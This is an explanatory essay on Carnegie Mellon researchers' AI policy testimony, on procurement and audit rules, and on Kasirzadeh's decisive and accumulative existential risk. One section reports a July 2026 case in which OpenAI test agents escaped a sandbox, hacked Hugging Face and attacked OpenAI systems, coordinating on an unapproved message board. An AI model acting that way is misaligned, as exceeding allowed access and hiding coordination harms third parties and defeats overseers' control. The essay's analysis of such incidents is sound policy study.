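In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets rules for federal agencies, required them to assess, test and monitor AI that could affect people's rights or safety, but did not require them to use the whole framework. OMB had published a draft only seven weeks after Krishnan spoke, so his testimony probably had little effect on it. The Trump administration replaced these rules in April 2025 but kept similar duties for what it called "high-impact" AI, and gave agencies a year to comply. Neither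 set of rules imposes these duties on hospitals or employers outside the federal government.

A labeling bill that Senators Brian Schatz and John Kennedy introduced in July 2023 also lapsed in January 2025. A 2024 California law came closer to what Krishnan wanted. It requires large AI providers to put hidden marks in AI-made images, video and audio and to offer a free tool to detect them. Legislators later moved its start date to August 2026. The law pairs a label with a detection tool, as Krishnan did, but technology companies were already developing such labels before he testified.

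Governments have adopted only part of his proposal on training data. Since January 2026, another California law has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, and the European Union has a similar rule for general-purpose models. Neither requires the independent audit he proposed, so readers largely have to trust the developer's account.

The response team has the clearest connection to Carnegie Mellon. Before the end of 2023, the Software Engineering Institute set up its own team for AI security incidents, focused on systems that matter to defense and national security. The team has a smaller job than the one Krishnan described, and the university did not need to persuade Congress to create a new body. In July 2025 the White House's AI plan proposed a center, led by the Department of Homeland Security, for sharing information about AI security threats.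 The proposal resembles part of Krishnan's idea, but other industries have had such centers since the 1990s, so the administration had other models to copy.

### Ghani on buying solutions

Senator Gary Peters, who chaired the hearing where Ghani testified, said that more than half of the AI tools federal agencies used in 2023 came from commercial vendors. In *Governing AI Through Acquisition and Procurement*, Ghani (2023) argued that agencies too often set out to buy "AI" before working out what problem they wanted to solve or whether AI would help, and that they should instead buy solutions to defined problems.

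His example was a system that matches unemployed people with training courses. He set out five steps for creating such a system responsibly, and wanted the contract to hold the vendor to each of them. For job training, they might work like this:

| Step | In the job-training program |
|---|---|
| Define the goals with the people affected | Get more people into lasting work without widening existing gaps |
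| Turn the goals into technical requirements | Rank courses by how much each improves a person's chance of a job |
| Build the system and document the choices | Record which past trainees the data cover and what counts as success |
| Test the system in a trial before deploying it | Compare the results with those of counselors working without it |
| Monitor both the system and the people using it | Check whether trainees still find work and how often counselors reject its advice |

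The technical requirements can determine who gets help. Suppose that 80 percent of one group would find work with training and 70 percent without it, while in another group the figures are 50 and 20 percent. Training 100 people would help 10 more find work in the first group and 30 more in the second. But if the contract rewarded the vendor for the share of trainees who found work, the system would favor the first group. Ghani warned that a system designed only for efficiency could leave behind people who are "more difficult or costly to help".

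He argued that agencies that use AI have to state values they could previously leave unsaid. Someone has to specify how much worse it is to overlook a person whom training would have helped than to waste a place on a course. Counselors make the same judgment every day, but each may make it differently and never write it down. If the agency doesn't decide, the vendor's developers will decide by default.

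Ghani recommended that agencies buy systems for specific uses, involve affected communities from the start, and train their purchasing staff. He also proposed common templates for requesting bids. Vendors would have to explain what a system was designed to achieve, how they had tested it, and which people it failed. Agencies would compare it with their existing decision process, and people harmed by a decision would get an explanation and a way to challenge it. The templates would also help agencies avoid long contracts, hidden costs, and software that made it hard to move their data elsewhere.

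During questioning he described police departments that wanted software to identify officers at risk of using unjustified force. Their contracts measured whether the system was running and whether people could log in, but not whether it reduced shootings. Another witness, Devaki Raj, said her company, CrowdAI, had built a model to find remote airstrips that drug traffickers used in South America. The model found every airstrip but also flagged so many dirt roads that analysts could not use it.

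Peters asked whether the government could standardize contract requirements. Ghani thought about 80 percent of them could be the same everywhere, including questions about how a vendor had built and tested its system. The other 20 percent, such as whether a service should put saving money ahead of helping more people, would depend on the program.

Will Roberts, who had led purchasing for the Defense Department's Joint AI Center, agreed that agencies should judge AI by its value to the people using it. But he warned that they could not fully plan an AI project before asking for bids, as they usually try to do, because they learn what they need as the work proceeds. Ghani's approach can allow for this, since he wanted contracts to begin with a phase for working out a system's goals and requirements. An agency would still need the right to change the plan or leave the contract if the trial went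 badly.

Senator James Lankford asked the panel to define responsible use of AI and remarked on the long pause that followed. Raj spoke of everyone benefiting equally, while Fei-Fei Li of Stanford said the answer depended on the use. Lankford also opposed a proposal to put a chief AI officer in every agency, comparing it to having "a screwdriver representative". Ghani also preferred training people throughout an agency to relying on one central team.

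Senator Rand Paul doubted that better contracts would protect the public at all. He pointed to the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, which had refused to give him even unclassified documents. Ghani's templates could make a vendor tell the agency buying a system how it works, but an agency that hides its activities from Congress can also hide the contract.

### Federal rules for buying AI

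Peters, the chairman Ghani was advising, already largely agreed with him. Peters had co-written a law, passed in December 2022, nine months before Ghani testified, that required OMB to make sure that contracts for AI protected privacy, civil rights and government data. He had also written a 2022 law on AI training for purchasing officials, and he had bills pending to train managers and create the chief AI officers that Lankford disliked.

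OMB published rules on buying AI in October 2024, and the Trump administration replaced them in April 2025. The newer rules direct agencies to avoid depending on a single vendor, to make sure they can move their data and models, and to keep testing systems after buying them. They also restrict vendors from training their public products on nonpublic government data. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, had to create a shared collection of guides and tools.

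Much of this matches Ghani's advice, particularly on shared materials and the danger of getting stuck with one vendor. But government buyers had worried about this danger for decades before they bought AI, and OMB's drafters had a legal duty to write rules regardless of Ghani's advice. The 2025 purchasing rules also gave little weight to his view that affected communities should take part from the start. In June 2024, Peters and Senator Thom Tillis introduced a broader bill on buying AI. The committee approved it, but the full Senate did not pass it before that Congress ended.

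Some purchases have gone against his main recommendation. In August 2025, GSA announced that federal agencies could have ChatGPT Enterprise for a year for $1 per agency. A single agency might use this general-purpose product for hundreds of tasks. Requiring a separate contract and trial for each task would be impractical, since many are as low-risk as editing an email. Ghani's approach still makes sense when staff want to use the same chatbot to decide who gets a benefit, but agencies no longer have an occasion to ask his questions when they buy it.

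The government has also put values into its contracts. In December 2025, OMB told agencies to require "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" from the language models they buy. Ghani had proposed that an agency work out the values for each problem with the people involved. OMB's two requirements instead apply to every purchase of a language model, and they would not help a job-training program decide whom to train first.

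### Forlizzi at the closed forum

Forlizzi spoke in October at an AI Insight Forum, one of a series of closed meetings that Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer organized with three colleagues. Investors, labor leaders and representatives of AI companies also took part. The forums were less formal than hearings and had no public transcript. Senator Richard Blumenthal had complained about this at Ghani's hearing, saying that people who gave senators their views privately should repeat them in public and under oath.

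Carnegie Mellon University's *Forlizzi Briefs Senators on AI in the Workforce* reports Forlizzi's recommendations. She wanted companies to involve workers in designing, developing and deploying new technology, including the training for it. She also wanted developers to plan for sustainable AI from the start of product development, and to have a process for working out which findings apply widely and which are specific to one workplace. She also asked for easily accessible training in digital skills for workers.

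Drawing on her research with hotel housekeepers, she told the senators that the housekeepers pushed carts weighing 200 to 300 pounds along routes chosen by software. A programmer who looked only at a list of rooms might never think about the weight of a cart. The example also helps explain her point about what applies widely, since most housekeepers might want to choose the order in which they clean rooms, but the best route depends on where a particular hotel has its elevators and linen closets.

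In May 2024, Schumer's group published a plan for AI legislation that encouraged companies to consult workers and unions as they develop and deploy AI. The Labor Department published principles that month calling for workers to have genuine input into the AI they use. Both resemble Forlizzi's first recommendation, but neither was binding. Unions had been asking for the same thing and their leaders also attended the forums, so senators would have heard the demand without her, but her research gave them specific evidence for it.

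### Advisory seats and House briefings

Krishnan also served on the National AI Advisory Committee, which Congress created to advise the president. He joined in 2022 and led its working group on the future of AI, but he spoke only for himself when he testified. The group worked on his idea of a response team, and later in 2023 the full committee recommended a system for reporting harmful events involving AI. Krishnan probably influenced that recommendation, but he was one of more than 20 members.

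At Krishnan's hearing, Cantwell asked what the committee had achieved. She asked whether it had decided how to handle deepfakes that threaten national security and those that harm consumers, which fall to different parts of the government. Espinel, also a committee member, said "the short answer is no" and that she could not discuss the committee's internal conversations in public. Krishnan offered to send Cantwell's office more information about his response team.

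Carnegie Mellon has also been a member of the Defense Department's academic council on responsible AI. The department has tried to apply such advice to its purchasing. Roberts told the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee that his center had asked companies to submit plans showing how they would follow the department's five principles for AI. It asked for plans partly because its staff were still learning what to demand and did not want to discourage companies from bidding.

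On September 27, 2023, Krishnan, Ghani, Hoda Heidari and Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon met privately with two House groups, the New Democrat Coalition's AI working group and the bipartisan Problem Solvers Caucus. Representative Susie Lee of Nevada, who has two degrees from the university, arranged the meetings. Carnegie Mellon quotes her praise for the discussion but does not identify any bill that came out of it. Private meetings can give legislators time to ask basic questions, but outsiders can't compare what the experts said with what the legislators later did.

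### The Tech Policy Forums

The Block Center for Technology and Society has since begun holding its own events for policymakers. *Block Tech Policy Forums* describes a need for continuing discussion among policymakers, experts and civil society. The first forum dealt with privacy regulation, which several senators at Krishnan's hearing had wanted Congress to settle before it turned to AI. The center argued that nearly every debate on technology, including those on AI and competition, involves questions about data.

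The center scheduled the second forum, on recommendation algorithms, for September 29, 2026, in Washington. These algorithms choose what people see in a social media feed, a list of search results or an online store. Ananya Sen of Heinz College organized the forum. Carnegie Mellon's Block Center announced panels on political discussion, competition between platforms, and the design of services for young people. Thomas Costello of Carnegie Mellon, who studies how people make decisions, was to moderate the first panel, with researchers from the University of Michigan, Johns Hopkins and the University of Pennsylvania.

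Recommendation algorithms suit the approach of Michael Luca, the center's new director, who wants to measure what policies do. A platform can show some users a chronological feed and others one ranked by an algorithm, then compare what they read and buy. Researchers can sometimes run such experiments themselves or study what happens when a law changes the rules. These studies would give legislators considering limits on teenagers' feeds more evidence than Krishnan could offer on audits that nobody had yet required.

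The center also hosted Representative Chris Deluzio, a Pennsylvania Democrat, and Jonathan Kanter, who led antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department under Biden. They and Kirsten Martin, the Heinz College dean, discussed how technology was changing who holds economic and political power, according to the Block Center for Technology and Society's *Block hosts Congressman Deluzio for Conversation on Technology and Influence*. The center chooses the subject and speakers at its own events. It can give researchers more time than a Senate committee would, but it also has to find critics itself, while at a hearing the other party usually invites one.

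## How this work bears on catastrophic risk

In *Testimony before the Subcommittee on Consumer Protection, Product Safety and Data Security*, Krishnan (2023) mentioned chemical and biological weapons only once, when describing his proposed response team. He linked to a paper by MIT researchers on whether chatbots could help people without scientific training cause a pandemic. He wanted the team to do classified as well as public work. The rest of his statement is mostly about bias, privacy, copyright, deepfakes and unreliable software.

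Ghani's statement to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee does not mention catastrophe. Neither professor was denying that larger dangers exist. Krishnan's hearing was about transparency and Ghani's was about purchasing, and witnesses usually keep to the subject. Both almost certainly knew of the wider debate, because leading AI scientists and executives had signed a public statement about the risk of extinction four months earlier. Their colleague Zico Kolter discussed such dangers at the K&L Gates conference in 2025, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, another colleague who spoke there, has written a detailed account of how ordinary AI harms could add up to a catastrophe.

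Advice written with hospitals and job centers in mind might still help against a catastrophe. One way to judge whether it would is to apply the advice to a real case in which AI agents got out of their developer's control.

### A test case from July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It ran them as agents in an isolated sandbox meant to keep them off the internet, with some safeguards switched off so that the results would show their full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents got around the controls, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-hosting company. They also attacked OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI had not intended either attack, and concluded that the models were trying to solve the test. GPT-5.6 Sol took part, but much of the activity came from a more capable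 research model that OpenAI used only internally.

There had been earlier signs of trouble. In May, agents began passing messages to one another through a piece of internal software, which OpenAI had not expected. In early July, they compromised that software and caused an outage.

Hugging Face announced an attack "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system" but did not identify the source, according to *OpenAI autonomous AI agent escaped security test and hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The following week, on July 21, OpenAI said the agent was its own. It published a fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on August 26. The same day, two METR staff members and a contractor for Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published their own findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which describes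 agents that coordinated the hack over several days on a shared message board nobody had approved.

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, disagreed with headlines that the agent had gone rogue. He told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, that the agent had done what it was asked and that "its way out of it was to cheat, basically". Either way, a general-purpose model had pursued its task by means that its developer did not want and had tried to prevent.

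Most of the measures that Krishnan and Ghani proposed would not have applied:

| Measure | Who it covers | When it starts | The July case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory use of the AI RMF | Federal agencies | When an agency designs, buys or uses AI | No effect, since OpenAI is a private company |
| Ghani's procurement rules | Agencies and their vendors | When an agency plans a purchase | No effect, since the research model was not for sale |
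| Krishnan's validation report | AI systems in high-stakes applications | Before deployment | No effect, since this was an internal test |
| Krishnan's response team | Vendors, organizations that deploy AI, and users | When someone reports a failure | Could have helped from mid-July, or from May if OpenAI had reported the early signs |

GPT-5.6 Sol is a partial exception. If an agency had been buying it to process benefit claims, Ghani's templates would have required OpenAI to answer questions about the model's tests and risks. A determined official might have interpreted the question about risks to include OpenAI's laboratory. But the contract would have covered the agency's use of the model, and the agents broke out during an experiment on OpenAI's computers.

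In the 2023 validation report, Krishnan wanted evaluators to test high-stakes systems in sandboxes before anyone relied on them. Sandbox testing must have seemed safe then, but the trouble in July 2026 started in a sandbox. He and two colleagues have since proposed accredited testing sites, which would need containment at least as strong as a developer's if they tested models this capable.

The response team is the most promising part of this work. For about a week, the public knew that an AI agent had broken into Hugging Face but not whose agent it was. OpenAI later identified other organizations whose exposed login details the agents had used. A team that received reports from everyone involved might have connected these events sooner and warned the other organizations.

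It could have done more in May by asking whether agents at other companies had also found ways to communicate. But Krishnan's statement includes no reporting requirement for developers, and a company has little reason to volunteer information about odd, embarrassing behavior that has not yet harmed anyone. Developers may keep quiet even about more serious events. Collins (2026), in *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*, reported a separate incident that OpenAI did not disclose promptly. A response team that relied on voluntary reports would probably have learned of the Hugging Face attack at the same time as everyone else.

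### Why rules about uses can miss the laboratory

A company trains a general-purpose model, tests it, lets its own staff use it and, perhaps months later, sells it. A hospital or agency chooses a use for it only after that. Ghani's contracts and Krishnan's validation reports both begin with that choice, but a model can become able to break into computer networks during training, before it has any customers.

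Testing a model for one use also reveals little about its other abilities. A hospital might test how often a model misses an infection and correctly find that it almost never does. That result would be useful, but it wouldn't show whether the model could damage the hospital's network.

The safeguards may differ too. The agents broke out in a setting where OpenAI had turned some protections off. OpenAI says the guardrails in its products would have identified the Hugging Face activity as unsafe. If so, an auditor who examined the product would have correctly reported that its guardrails worked.

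There is still a good case for rules about uses. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a tool the software company Epic built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in Epic's internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. No general test of a model's abilities would have caught this. Ghani made a similar point when he told senators that a framework covering every use of AI was probably unrealistic.

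*Complex systems perspective in assessing risks in artificial intelligence* observes that people who work on AI disagree about whether the technology is risky in itself or only in particular applications. Lawmakers can act without settling this question by attaching some duties to uses, such as hiring, and others to a model's capabilities, whether or not anyone has bought the model.

If a developer's duties depend on what a model can do, the developer has to test the model for dangerous abilities, and in July the test itself was the dangerous step. A rule imposing such duties would therefore have to cover how the developer runs the test, including who watches the agents and who can stop them. None of the measures in the table covers this.

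### Reporting and outside testing

Incident reporting and independent testing would help with both the sepsis tool and the sandbox escape. In each case someone has to receive the report, confirm it, find out who else is exposed and circulate a fix. A doctor swamped by false alerts and a company whose servers an agent has entered could report to the same office, but different specialists would have to handle each report.

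Outside testing is useful in both cases because developers have reasons to judge their own products favorably. Epic's own tests overstated how well its tool worked. In the July case, OpenAI and the outside investigators published separate accounts, so readers could compare them. But the investigators presumably relied on OpenAI for access, and their findings appeared more than a month after the attack became public.

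People who disagree sharply about the future of AI have endorsed such measures. *AI 2027* forecasts that AI will overtake human ability within a few years, while *AI as Normal Technology* predicts slow change over decades. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor et al. (2025) support transparency from developers, independent audits, and keeping AI from autonomously controlling critical systems.

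Agreement has not produced much capacity to respond. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on prevention and neglect what organizations should do together when it fails. He says companies spend too little on shared emergency plans because most of the benefit goes to competitors and the public rather than the company that pays. He suggests borrowing from nuclear safety and pandemic planning, where organizations agree on their roles in advance and have a standing place to coordinate. Krishnan's response team could have provided such a place, and public money would have eased the problem of who pays.

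Reporting lets people learn from one failure in time to prevent the next, so it helps prevent catastrophe only if the early failures are survivable, as the July attack was. People who fear a sudden catastrophe doubt that there will always be such a warning, while others expect a long series of smaller harms. Kasirzadeh has done the most at Carnegie Mellon to explain how these two expectations differ.

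### Decisive and accumulative catastrophe

Kasirzadeh is an assistant professor of philosophy with a courtesy appointment in the Software and Societal Systems Department, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Faculty Spotlight*. Her subject is existential risk, which covers human extinction and any decline from which humanity could never recover. This is narrower than catastrophic risk, since people could recover from many catastrophes, but she says a weaker form of her argument also applies to catastrophic risk.

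*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls the usual view the decisive hypothesis. In this view, the danger is an abrupt event caused by an AI system far more intelligent than people. The view rests on two ideas that the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized. The orthogonality thesis is that a system can combine any level of intelligence with any goal, however trivial. The instrumental convergence thesis is that very different goals lead to the same intermediate steps, such as gathering resources and preventing anyone from switching the system off. Bostrom imagined a superintelligent machine that makes paper clips and might kill people, without any hostility toward them, because they could turn it off and their bodies contain atoms it could use.

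The July attack fits part of this pattern. The agents had a harmless goal, solving a test, and broke into another company's computers to achieve it. Woodward may be right that nothing rebelled, but the decisive hypothesis does not require a rebellion. It requires a system that can spread through the economy faster than anyone can respond, but OpenAI detected these agents and investigated.

Kasirzadeh's alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, begins with the harms that researchers on fairness, privacy and work already study. It has four premises:

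1. Many different AI systems each cause limited damage, none of it a threat to humanity.
2. The damage spreads along the connections between particular parts of society, such as from job losses to politics.
3. Harms from different systems interact, so their combined effect is larger than the sum of the separate effects.
4. Society gradually loses its ability to correct itself, until a shock that it could once have survived causes a collapse it cannot reverse.

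She compares this to climate change, in which no single emission matters much. The analysis draws on research on complex systems, such as studies of how one power station's failure can overload others and black out a region.

Her illustration, set in 2040, is called the "perfect storm MISTER", which stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement. In this scenario, fake video and personalized propaganda have made public debate almost impossible. Criminals attack households through connected appliances. Governments watch nearly everyone, and people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1 percent own more than 70 percent of the world's wealth.

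Then an AI-driven cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents. Already unstable financial markets collapse, and riots follow. Order is harder to restore because people no longer believe official announcements. Governments are too busy at home to cooperate, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilization does not recover. If the world had been more stable beforehand, the same attack might have caused only a month of severe disruption.

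The third premise matters a great deal, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a healthy society has a 1 percent chance of collapsing after a severe shock, and five kinds of AI harm have weakened it. If each harm adds one percentage point, the chance rises to 6 percent, and removing one harm lowers it by one point. If each harm doubles the chance, it rises to 32 percent, and removing one harm lowers it by 16 points. Kasirzadeh's argument depends on the harms combining in a way closer to multiplication than addition, but she does not estimate how strong the effect is.

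### Would such a collapse be permanent, and how likely is it?

One of the two objections Kasirzadeh answers is that civilizations have collapsed before and humanity survived every time. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected than any earlier one, and gives the Covid-19 pandemic as an example of a local crisis that soon became global. The pandemic shows how fast a crisis can spread. It is weaker evidence that the damage would last, because supply chains and economies mostly recovered within a few years, partly thanks to the same global connections that had spread the disease. To support her hypothesis, she needs to explain why nobody could rebuild, and this is the least developed part of her argument.

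Another objection is that nobody can track so many small harms or predict their combined effect. Kasirzadeh considers this complexity an advantage because it is realistic and directs attention to warning signs. She acknowledges that researchers don't yet know which signs to watch, when a disruption becomes critical, or how to calculate the combined risk. Without at least a rough threshold, a regulator could not distinguish a society close to collapse from one in temporary difficulty.

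The scenario also includes private laboratories that use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. An engineered pandemic could kill on a catastrophic scale even in a society with full employment and a free press. Some of the scenario's danger therefore comes from threats that would be serious without any slow decline, which makes it hard to tell how much the social harms add.

Kasirzadeh's only claim about likelihood is that there is no inherent reason to think the accumulative path is less plausible than the decisive one. She wants researchers to test the idea with computer simulations. Her paper makes a good case that such a path is possible and that risk researchers had neglected it, but it gives policymakers no basis for deciding how much to spend on addressing it.

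Other researchers hold similar views. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argue that present AI harms can make other existential threats worse. For instance, a country whose citizens distrust all official information would find it harder to contain a pandemic. This claim is more modest than Kasirzadeh's and easier to accept, since the harms only have to weaken the response to a disaster that something else causes. One expert surveyed in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) thought the top misconception about catastrophic risk was that it comes from rogue AI and not from slow structural harms. The paper includes only selected answers, so readers can't tell from it how many experts agree.

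### Where the Carnegie Mellon research would fit

If Kasirzadeh is right, much of the work in Pittsburgh bears on catastrophic risk, whether or not the researchers intended it to. The voter guide and Krishnan's content labels address manipulation. Research on housekeepers and regional labor markets concerns the economy. Studies of child welfare scores and COMPAS deal with rights and trust in public agencies. A wrong child welfare score can break up a family, which is reason enough to study the tool, but correcting one county's software would hardly change the chance that civilization collapses.

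Job loss has a stronger claim to be a catastrophic risk because its effects could reach every country at once. Kasirzadeh imagines the loss of 40 percent of jobs, which is far beyond the current evidence. The clearest American finding so far concerns only the youngest workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. Publishing labor data sooner would show whether job losses were approaching Kasirzadeh's scenario.

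Kasirzadeh thinks the two kinds of risk need different institutions. To prevent a decisive catastrophe, she recommends central control modeled on the treaties that limit nuclear weapons, with international monitoring of the most advanced development. For accumulative risk, she proposes a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do when they look for threats to the whole banking system. Krishnan prefers to leave regulation mostly to existing agencies, an approach that is close to Kasirzadeh's network but would do little about a research model in a laboratory.

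### The dispute over priorities

Many people who work on present harms want no connection to existential risk. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as *Big bang, low bar* recounts. Such critics argue that attention is limited and that bias and surveillance already harm people. They also argue that stories about all-powerful machines help the companies selling the technology by making it sound impressive and moving the discussion to future harms, for which nobody can be blamed yet.

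Matthew Butterick, a writer and lawyer who is suing several AI companies over copyright, made a related criticism after the Hugging Face attack. In *Big AI to humanity*, Butterick (2026) accepts that an AI catastrophe could happen through failures of alignment, where a system does not do what its makers intend. But he objects to science-fiction scenarios because they give people something to fear without pointing to realistic policies.

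Some critics also reject the Carnegie Mellon approach. In *Six Problems With Talking About the “Ethical” or “Responsible” Use of “AI”*, Bender and Muldowney (2026) call it an "untenable middle ground" to acknowledge the harms of AI systems while leaving room for responsible use. They blame the systems, the companies behind them and the governments that support those companies, and think better user habits will not help. A center that gives grants for responsible AI is an example of the middle ground they reject.

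The opposite complaint is that concern about present harms keeps people from thinking about larger ones. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *The left is missing out on AI*, argues that the American left has mostly chosen to mock or ignore AI even though it could affect billions of lives. He quotes Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who wrote that the left had "completely abdicated their role in this discussion". Achiam's employer has an interest in people thinking AI is important. The essay also gives better evidence that the left is uninterested in AI than that concern about present harms is the reason. People who dismiss AI as hype may be giving little thought to its present harms either.

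A third group thinks the two agendas mostly support each other. The essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that people should generally doubt claims that one worry displaces another, though it accepts that this sometimes happens. The July case suggests that audits, incident reports and people with the technical skill to read them are useful for both agendas. The overlap is only partial, because some measures, such as equalizing a model's recall across racial groups or strengthening an agent's sandbox, help with only one agenda.

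### What the survey experiments found

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested whether talk of extinction makes people care less about present harms. Their 2025 paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people. Study 1 had 3,000 participants in the United States, Study 2 had 1,500 there and 1,500 in Britain, and Study 3 had 4,800, all American.

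The researchers divided participants into four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone consistent across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

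The table gives the main effects of the existential headlines. The adjusted p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least that large by chance, corrected for the number of tests. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
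| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

If the headlines had distracted people, the ratings of immediate harm should have fallen. Only one of those six results is negative, and it narrowly missed statistical significance. The larger Study 3 did not reproduce it. In Study 1, the headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing immediate harm. Participants in Study 3 generally rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, though they expected both to have a similar impact.

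This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, in which frightening headlines make ordinary readers forget about bias or job losses. But the experiments measured opinions after one brief exposure, and years of such coverage might have a different effect. Participants could also give both kinds of harm a higher score, while the Block Center cannot spend the same grant on two projects, and a senator with five minutes for questions has to leave some out.

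The more serious version of the argument is about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the dispute as unresolved. It contrasts the experiments with the view of Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible, and notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) looked at wider evidence and found the distraction argument largely unsupported, because attention to immediate concerns held steady or grown while people also discussed existential risk. That makes a large diversion of attention unlikely, but attention to present harms might have grown faster without that discussion.

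NIST's recent shift from fairness toward national security shows how hard it is to identify a cause. Critics could say that concern about extinction distracted from fairness, but the shift followed a change of president, and an administration that objected to the fairness work might have cut it even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

### The case for resilience

Several writers in 2026 have tried to get past the dispute by focusing on resilience, a society's ability to withstand damage and recover. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a nonprofit research group with resilience as one of its main themes. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, so they argue that aligning models and restricting access to them cannot be the only protection. They consider resilience the most neglected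 defense and write that it "must become central". Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, published by RAND, makes a parallel case to national security officials for putting resilience and risk management at the core of American AI strategy.

This appeals to people on both sides because it does not depend on a forecast. A hospital that can run for a week without its computers is better off after an AI-driven cyberattack, a botched software update or a flood. This approach also addresses Kasirzadeh's fourth premise, since the collapse she describes happens only when society has lost its capacity to recover.

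Resilience is a weaker answer to the decisive hypothesis. Preparation can make an attack harder, for example by fixing software flaws before an agent finds them, but humanity cannot recover from extinction. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the Substack writer oliviahelens objects to the outlook behind resilience. She thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labor market of 2035, but that they overlook the possibility that AI will change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. If she is right, policies designed for recoverable damage could leave out the most important cases. Kapoor and his colleagues can reply that they call for a range of defenses, including alignment, and that nobody has shown alignment alone to be dependable.

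Of the Carnegie Mellon units, AI-SDM does the work closest to resilience, because it builds tools for the days after a disaster. Its damage-mapping system already helps with hurricanes and could in principle help after an attack on infrastructure. But the system depends on slow uploads over a working phone network, so it might not work in Kasirzadeh's scenario, where the collapse begins with power outages on three continents.
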